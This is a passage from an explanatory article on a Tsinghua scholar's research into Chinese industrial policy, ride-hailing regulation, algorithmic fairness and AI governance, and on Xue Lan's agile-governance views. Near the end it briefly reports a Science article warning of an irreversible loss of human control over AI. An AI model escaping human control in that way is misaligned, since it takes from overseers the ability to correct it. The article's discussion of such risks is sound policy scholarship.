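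Electric cars are the most favourable case. Chinese consumers bought only 319 in 2009, out of more than 13.5 million passenger cars. The government then paid much of its subsidy through the buyer, up to 60,000 yuan a car in 2013 and 12,600 by 2022, with more for cars with a longer range. Branstetter and Li consider this a key reason for the industry's success, because manufacturers had to win customers to get the money. But they don't give a final verdict, because hundreds of companies entered the market and many were losing money.

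Shipbuilding is a counterexample. Subsidies of about 550 billion yuan raised investment by 270% and the entry of new shipyards by 200%. When there were too many yards, the government closed some and favoured state-owned ones over more efficient rivals. The industry took a large share of the world market, but the economists who studied it concluded that the costs outweighed the gains. If competition under state support usually ended with officials deciding which firms survive, "quasi-market" would be a poor description of it. The description would be equally poor if political connections decided which firms got the money, and Branstetter and Li cite studies that found this for innovation subsidies.

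Chip policy is harder to judge. In 2014 China created a national investment fund for the industry, the "Big Fund", which raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round and was supposed to invest much as a private fund would. By 2019 it had earned a 125% return on its shares in listed companies. In 2022 the authorities detained or arrested a dozen chip executives, fund managers and officials linked to it. One of its largest investments, Tsinghua Unigroup, had received at least 28.4 billion yuan and could not repay its debts.

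The investments may have succeeded despite the scandals. *Research on the innovation incentive effect of the National Industrial Investment Fund* (2024), which covers listed chip companies from 2009 to 2021, reports that the fund significantly increased innovation at the companies it backed by easing their access to finance and monitoring their managers more closely. The industry as a whole looks less healthy. *Research on evaluation of the technological innovation efficiency of the semiconductor industry in China* (2024) reports that fewer than a fifth of 76 listed companies made fully efficient use of their research staff, money and equipment between 2019 and 2022. Design was above average, while manufacturing and packaging were weak, a pattern similar to the one Chen and Xue saw in 2008.

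American export controls also make the effects of China's industrial policy harder to judge. The rules of October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced chip technology and to the American citizens and residents who worked on it. Any later slowdown therefore reflects American as well as Chinese policy. Such a slowdown also supports Chen and Xue's concern about an industry whose factories depended on foreign licences and equipment.

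### Which policies, and where

The economist Hanming Fang, with Ming Li and Guangli Lu, built a large policy database that can be used to compare different kinds of support. SCCEI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy* summarises their results. Cash and land subsidies are associated with more new companies and more investment, while support for research, industrial clusters and equity investment is more strongly associated with productivity growth. These are correlations, and officials may offer research support to industries that are already improving. Still, they suggest that "does industrial policy work?" is too broad a question, because a policy that brings many new companies into an industry may do little to raise their productivity.

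Fang and his co-authors also found that many local governments copy policies, especially from cities in the same province. Companies in cities that copied gained less in sales, profits and productivity than companies in cities that wrote their own policies. Chen's dual-incentives model would predict this copying.

### The Global Innovation Hubs Index

Chen's rankings compare cities directly. She and her colleagues describe their approach in the 2021 book on science and technology centres and in a 2023 article on the indicator system behind the Global Innovation Hubs Index. Tsinghua lists the index's yearly reports under "research reports and public media", separately from her journal papers, so their appearance on *Nature*'s website doesn't mean they went through the journal's peer review. She also led a similar index of industrial sustainability in the Asia-Pacific region, which appeared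 on *Science*'s website in 2022 and 2023.

An index of this type generally converts each measure to a common scale, gives it a weight and adds up the results, so the weights can determine the ranking. Suppose one city scores 90 for research and 50 for its economy, while another scores 70 and 80. With equal weights, the second city wins by 75 to 70. If research counts for 70% of the total, the first wins by 78 to 73.

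A ranking can show mayors where their city is weak, but it is poor evidence of whether industrial policy works. A city may rank highly because of its subsidies, or because it had strong universities and rich companies long before the subsidies began.

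## From digital regulation to AI governance

Since 2010, Chen has also written about how governments make decisions about technologies whose effects nobody can yet measure, whereas subsidy studies look back at existing technologies. In about 2020, she extended this work to the digital economy, a subject closely related to AI. Tsinghua University's list gives titles, co-authors and journals for most of this work but no summaries, so her research topics are easier to establish than her conclusions.

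### Deciding before the facts are in

Chen's first case was genetically modified rice. In 2009 China's agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two insect-resistant varieties, after field trials that grew larger at each stage. Critics disputed the health and environmental risks, and the certificates expired in 2014 without any legal commercial planting. Chen, Xue, Zhao Jing and Z. L. Lin published their article on the approval in 2010, during the dispute, and placed the case in an era of "post-normal science".

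The philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz coined that term for problems in which the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and a decision is urgent. They argued that scientists can't settle such problems alone, and that the people who will live with the result should help judge the evidence. Another trial might show whether the rice harms butterflies, but not how much risk a country should accept for a bigger harvest.

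In 2017 Chen published "How to Cope with Deep Uncertainty in Industrial Policy Decision". Uncertainty is "deep" when experts cannot agree on the odds of different outcomes, or even on how the system works. The RAND researchers Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006), in *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, recommend looking for strategies that work well across many plausible futures, with computer programs to help compare them. A government choosing between battery and hydrogen cars can serve as an illustration, with invented figures:

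| Policy | Benefit if batteries win | Benefit if hydrogen wins | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back batteries only | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Back hydrogen only | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Back both | 70 | 65 | 30 |

If officials knew that batteries had a 70% chance of winning, they should back batteries alone, which gives an average benefit of 76, compared with 68.5 for backing both. Without reliable odds, backing both is safer because it never falls more than 30 short of the best policy, though it isn't the best policy in either future.

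The article came out a few months after Justin Lin and Zhang Weiying debated industrial policy. Its title starts from a difficulty like the one Zhang raised about foresight, but treats it as something officials might manage. How they might do so was a more useful question than the one that dominated the debate, at least by the standard of Geng Shu (2019), who complained in the *Journal of Public Administration* that both men had repeated old positions. Geng pointed out that industrial policies have succeeded in some cases and failed in others, so no general verdict on them is possible.

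Chen returned to the subject in 2022 with "Information, Rules and Discretion", on public policy-making under uncertainty. Choosing between rules and discretion involves a familiar trade-off. A rule that limits driverless cars to 60 kilometres an hour is predictable and easy to enforce, but may be wrong for a car that no one has built yet. An instruction to drive "safely" lets officials use new information, but also lets them treat two companies differently for no good reason. A government that knows little about a technology therefore has reason to allow discretion and to collect information that would later justify a firm rule. In another article that year, Chen and W. H. Kong examined the role of experts in decisions about COVID-19, when officials had to act before the science was settled.

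Her position is clearest in *政策协调、不确定性与大型技术系统创新* (Chen, Sun Jun and Fu Yuhang, 2024), which traces fifty years of China's attempts to catch up in nuclear reactor technology. A country trying to catch up wants both a large market and its own technology, but buying foreign designs to expand quickly can leave it dependent on them. Domestic suppliers could develop alternatives, but a factory that makes reactor parts has few other customers, so it will not invest unless it expects orders.

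Chen and her co-authors found that policy coordination can reduce this uncertainty about supply and demand. They identified four main mechanisms: the will of the state, administrative orders, signals of consensus and market competition. They concluded that a government must combine several of these with a hard target for the share of equipment made at home to escape dependence.

The hard target is a notable addition, since in 2011 Chen had described nuclear policy as softly enforced. It also brings her closer to writers who stress command from above, although consensus is still one of the mechanisms. But this is one industry with a handful of buyers, and the uncertainty is commercial. A firm domestic target can reassure a supplier of reactor parts, and might do the same for a maker of chip equipment, but it would not help a regulator judge whether a new AI system is safe.

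### Ride-hailing and agile regulation

From 2017 to early 2020, Chinese AI policy combined ambitious goals and heavy investment with minimal regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Chen's first listed article on digital platforms appeared in 2020, as that period ended. R. H. Wang, Z. C. Li, T. M. Han and Chen used ride-hailing as a case study for an "agile regulatory model" of the platform economy. Agile regulation means adjusting rules quickly and often as a technology and its risks become clearer.

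Ride-hailing was a natural choice because existing law did not fit it. Companies such as Didi and Uber let private drivers carry paying passengers, which made them look like unlicensed taxi firms. Many Chinese cities took no action or tried to ban the service. Shanghai also treated it as illegal at first, but on 8 October 2015 it gave Didi the country's first licence for a ride-hailing platform. SPPM's teaching case *互联网+约租车模式的“合法化”之路* describes this as a change from prohibition to cooperation. In May 2016 Didi and a Shanghai taxi company began a trial of special licences for the cars.

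Two days after Shanghai issued the platform licence, the transport ministry published draft national rules for comment. Three scholars responded in *网络约租车规制中的法律问题* (2016), a set of short papers on the legal questions. Gao Qinwei thought the market could deal with most of the problems and that the government should step in only if the market and self-regulation both failed. Fu Weigang objected that the draft mainly protected taxi companies, at the expense of passengers. Wu Tao thought it better to reform the taxi trade itself by removing limits on the number of taxis, so that taxis and ride-hailing services could compete.

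The final rules, issued in July 2016, legalised ride-hailing across the country and left many details to local governments. Beijing and Shanghai then restricted the work to drivers with local household registration. In 2018, after drivers on Didi's carpooling service murdered two passengers, the company suspended the service and the authorities sent inspectors into the platform companies.

This history offers some support for agile regulation. Shanghai could try a licence before the ministry had finished its rules, and regulators could tighten supervision when they learned of a danger. The approach also had weaknesses. Local governments used their freedom to exclude migrant drivers, which had little to do with new information about the technology, and the toughest safety measures came only after people had died.

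The effects of quick interventions may also fade quickly. In *行政检查、行政约谈能提升平台规制的效果吗?*, Liu Ruoxuan and Fan Bo (2023) studied inspections of ride-hailing platforms and official "talks", in which regulators summon a company and press it to change. They measured the mood of posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, before and after each intervention. Both tools improved public feeling at the time, inspections more reliably than talks, but neither had a lasting effect. Public feeling is an imperfect measure of safety, since an inspection can reassure passengers without changing how a company checks its drivers. Still, the result suggests that an agile regulator has to intervene repeatedly with the same company.

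Chinese law has a related idea, "inclusive and prudent" regulation. A regulation on the business environment, in force since January 2020, directs officials to apply it to new technologies and business models. Liu Quan (2022) explained in the law journal *法学研究* that the government gives a new business time and room for trial and error, and intervenes according to the size of the risk to the public. He warned that this flexibility makes regulation unpredictable. His remedies include open decision-making, formal experiments, stronger supervision of regulators, and protection for companies and officials who make honest mistakes. They are meant to limit officials' discretion without removing it, which is the difficulty Chen named in her 2022 title.

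### New infrastructure, digital trust and fintech

Chen also studied how the government promotes digital technology. In 2021 she and H. C. L. Bu, who appears to be the B. Chulu of the "quasi-market" article, published "Industrial Policy in the Digital Age", a case study of "new infrastructure". Chinese officials use this term for 5G networks, data centres, electric-car chargers and similar projects. The NDRC's 2020 definition explicitly included AI and computing centres.

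Infrastructure suits the quasi-market role that Bu and Chen proposed the next year, because many firms can use it. A public computing centre, for example, lowers costs for every AI developer that rents time on it. The government still has to guess how much computing power developers will want. A local official seeking revenue and promotion may also build a data centre that stands half empty.

People also have to be willing to use what the government and companies build. Chen's single-author article on this subject, "Digital Trust and Technological Orders", appeared in the design journal *Decoration* (装饰) in 2022 and discusses trust "in the Age of Intelligence". A ride-hailing passenger who gets into a stranger's car relies on the platform's identity checks, ratings and location tracking. These tools can replace personal acquaintance, but the passenger then has to trust the company that runs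 them.

At a Hong Kong conference in June 2023, Chen presented a paper on the "dynamic co-evolution" of disruptive technologies and regulatory politics in China's financial technology industry. Online lending between individuals illustrates how each changes in response to the other. Platforms multiplied while regulation was light. In response to frauds and failures, the authorities imposed strict rules from 2016, and by late 2020 they had closed the last platforms. Chen and Naughton had earlier applied the idea of co-evolution to the whole Chinese economy, but it is easier to test in a single industry, where researchers can date each new product and rule. Co-evolution also complicates agile regulation, because companies may redesign their products to escape the rules.

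Her other digital work is about manufacturing and public administration. With colleagues in Germany, Brazil and China, she surveyed practitioners on how "Industry 4.0", the use of connected digital technology in factories, affects employment and the environment. In 2023 she presented papers on digital public infrastructure and on a local government's use of blockchain, a shared tamper-resistant record.

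### Algorithmic fairness and governance

The item on Chen's list most directly about AI is "International Experience and Chinese Exploration of Algorithm Fairness and Algorithm Governance", which she wrote with J. Sun and Xue. Sun is probably Sun Jun, her co-author on the nuclear paper and a doctoral student at SPPM in 2024. The five-page article appeared in the magazine *China Reform*. It is listed without a year among the works of 2022.

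Algorithmic fairness is hard to regulate partly because it has several definitions that can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply for a loan, and 60 from the first town but only 30 from the second would repay it. A perfectly accurate algorithm would approve only those 90 people. It would treat everyone who would repay alike, but it would approve 60% of applicants from the first town and 30% from the second. To approve 45% from each town, the lender would have to reject 15 people from the first who would repay and accept 15 from the second who would not. A regulator who requires fairness therefore has to specify which definition applies, even when the algorithm is perfectly accurate.

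By 2022 there was much international experience to draw on. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine, and in 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law that sorted systems by risk. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have automated hiring tools checked for bias. The American and European debates were largely about discrimination by race or sex in areas such as jobs, credit and policing.

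China's early rules dealt more with platforms' power over their customers and workers. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Chinese consumers had complained that apps charged loyal customers more than new ones. Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. They let users switch off personalised recommendations and require platforms to protect workers whose orders and pay depend on an algorithm. Some companies must also register their algorithms with the government.

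Ride-hailing shows why AI governance follows from Chen's earlier work. A licence determines who may run a platform, but an algorithm matches drivers with passengers and sets fares. An inspector can check a driver's papers at the roadside, but needs the company's data and enough expertise to interpret it to find out whether the platform charges two passengers different prices for the same trip. Regulators therefore depend on the companies for information, much as the ministries in Chen's studies of industrial policy depend on experts.

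The article shows that Chen has worked on AI governance in the ordinary sense of the term, as first-named author alongside one of China's leading specialists. But it predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and fairness in pricing, lending or recommendations is a different problem from controlling a general-purpose model that can write software and act on its own.

### Chen's public statements

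On 12 June 2023 the Shanghai news site The Paper published an interview with Chen in its "Dialogue with Scholars" column, on how to view industrial policy disputes and the future of the digital economy. China's internet regulator had published draft rules for generative AI in April and would issue the final version in July. But the interview was on the broader subject she had worked on for years, and its title does not mention AI.

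Chen's list ends in December 2023, and the only later work on record here, the 2024 nuclear paper, is not about AI. Any statement of her views on today's AI systems would therefore have to come from later papers or talks not covered here. She has treated the promotion of digital technology as a proper subject of industrial policy, and has studied its regulation through platforms, finance and algorithms. Her titles up to 2023 mention unfairness, loss of trust and effects on jobs and the environment, but not AI-assisted weapons, loss of human control or other severe dangers. This is not evidence that she dismisses such dangers, since few scholars of industrial policy wrote about them before 2023.

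### Xue Lan on agile governance

Xue has spoken about AI much more openly. He explained agile governance to Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance*, a podcast episode recorded in Dalian in 2026. Regulators normally study a problem thoroughly, consult experts and the people affected, and then issue comprehensive rules. Xue said that AI has changed by the time they finish, so they have to move fast and accept rules that are incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies.

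Xue uses the word "agile", as does the 2020 ride-hailing article, and he and Chen both use the idea of co-evolution. In a speech to a Tsinghua conference (*Xue Lan on AI Governance*, 2026), Xue compared AI with the car, which changed society only after governments and companies had built roads and petrol stations and introduced insurance and traffic law. He said AI will similarly need rules on data and liability, audits, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision. He recalled officials in California who considered driverless lorries technically ready for long-haul routes but expected drivers' unions to hold them back. Taxi companies had resisted ride-hailing in China in much the same way.

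At least in their published work, Xue recommends a way of governing and speaks as an adviser to the state, while Chen mostly studies how officials make decisions, including the bargaining and local self-interest that can spoil a sensible plan. Her research on local governments is a reason for caution about Xue's proposal, because cooperation between a regulator and a company is riskier when the regulator's city depends on the company for taxes.

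The larger difficulty for agile governance is irreversible harm. A city can withdraw a bad ride-hailing rule after six months, but correcting mistakes quickly doesn't help if the first one is a catastrophe. Xue co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", an article in *Science* led by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) reported. The article warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control, and called on governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable models. These measures are much more restrictive than a sandbox. One can reconcile the two positions by keeping light, adjustable rules for ordinary uses and firm limits for the most dangerous systems, but someone has to decide in advance which systems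 those are. In July 2026 Xue discussed AI's risks and China's responsibilities again in an interview with the *People's Daily*, which the newsletter Pekingnology introduced to English readers.

### I-AIIG's research on the AI industry

The institute Xue directs has a research programme close to Chen's field. Tsinghua University's *Governance of the AI Industry and Industrial Applications* (2026) describes studies of AI companies, the cities where they cluster, and how AI and the industries that adopt it change together. The main example is driverless cars, which raise questions about safety, accountability, coordination between regulators and public trust. The only project listed is on "inclusive and prudential" supervision of new business models, the approach that Chinese law prescribes for companies like Didi.

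Chen's studies of chips, ride-hailing and digital trust would be relevant to this programme. Its description names no researchers, so it gives little indication of whether she takes part. Tsinghua University's *ZHAO Jing*, a profile on I-AIIG's website, lists Chen's co-author Zhao Jing as a research fellow at the institute and gives her subjects as theories of the policy process and industrial policy, the two fields in which Chen became known.
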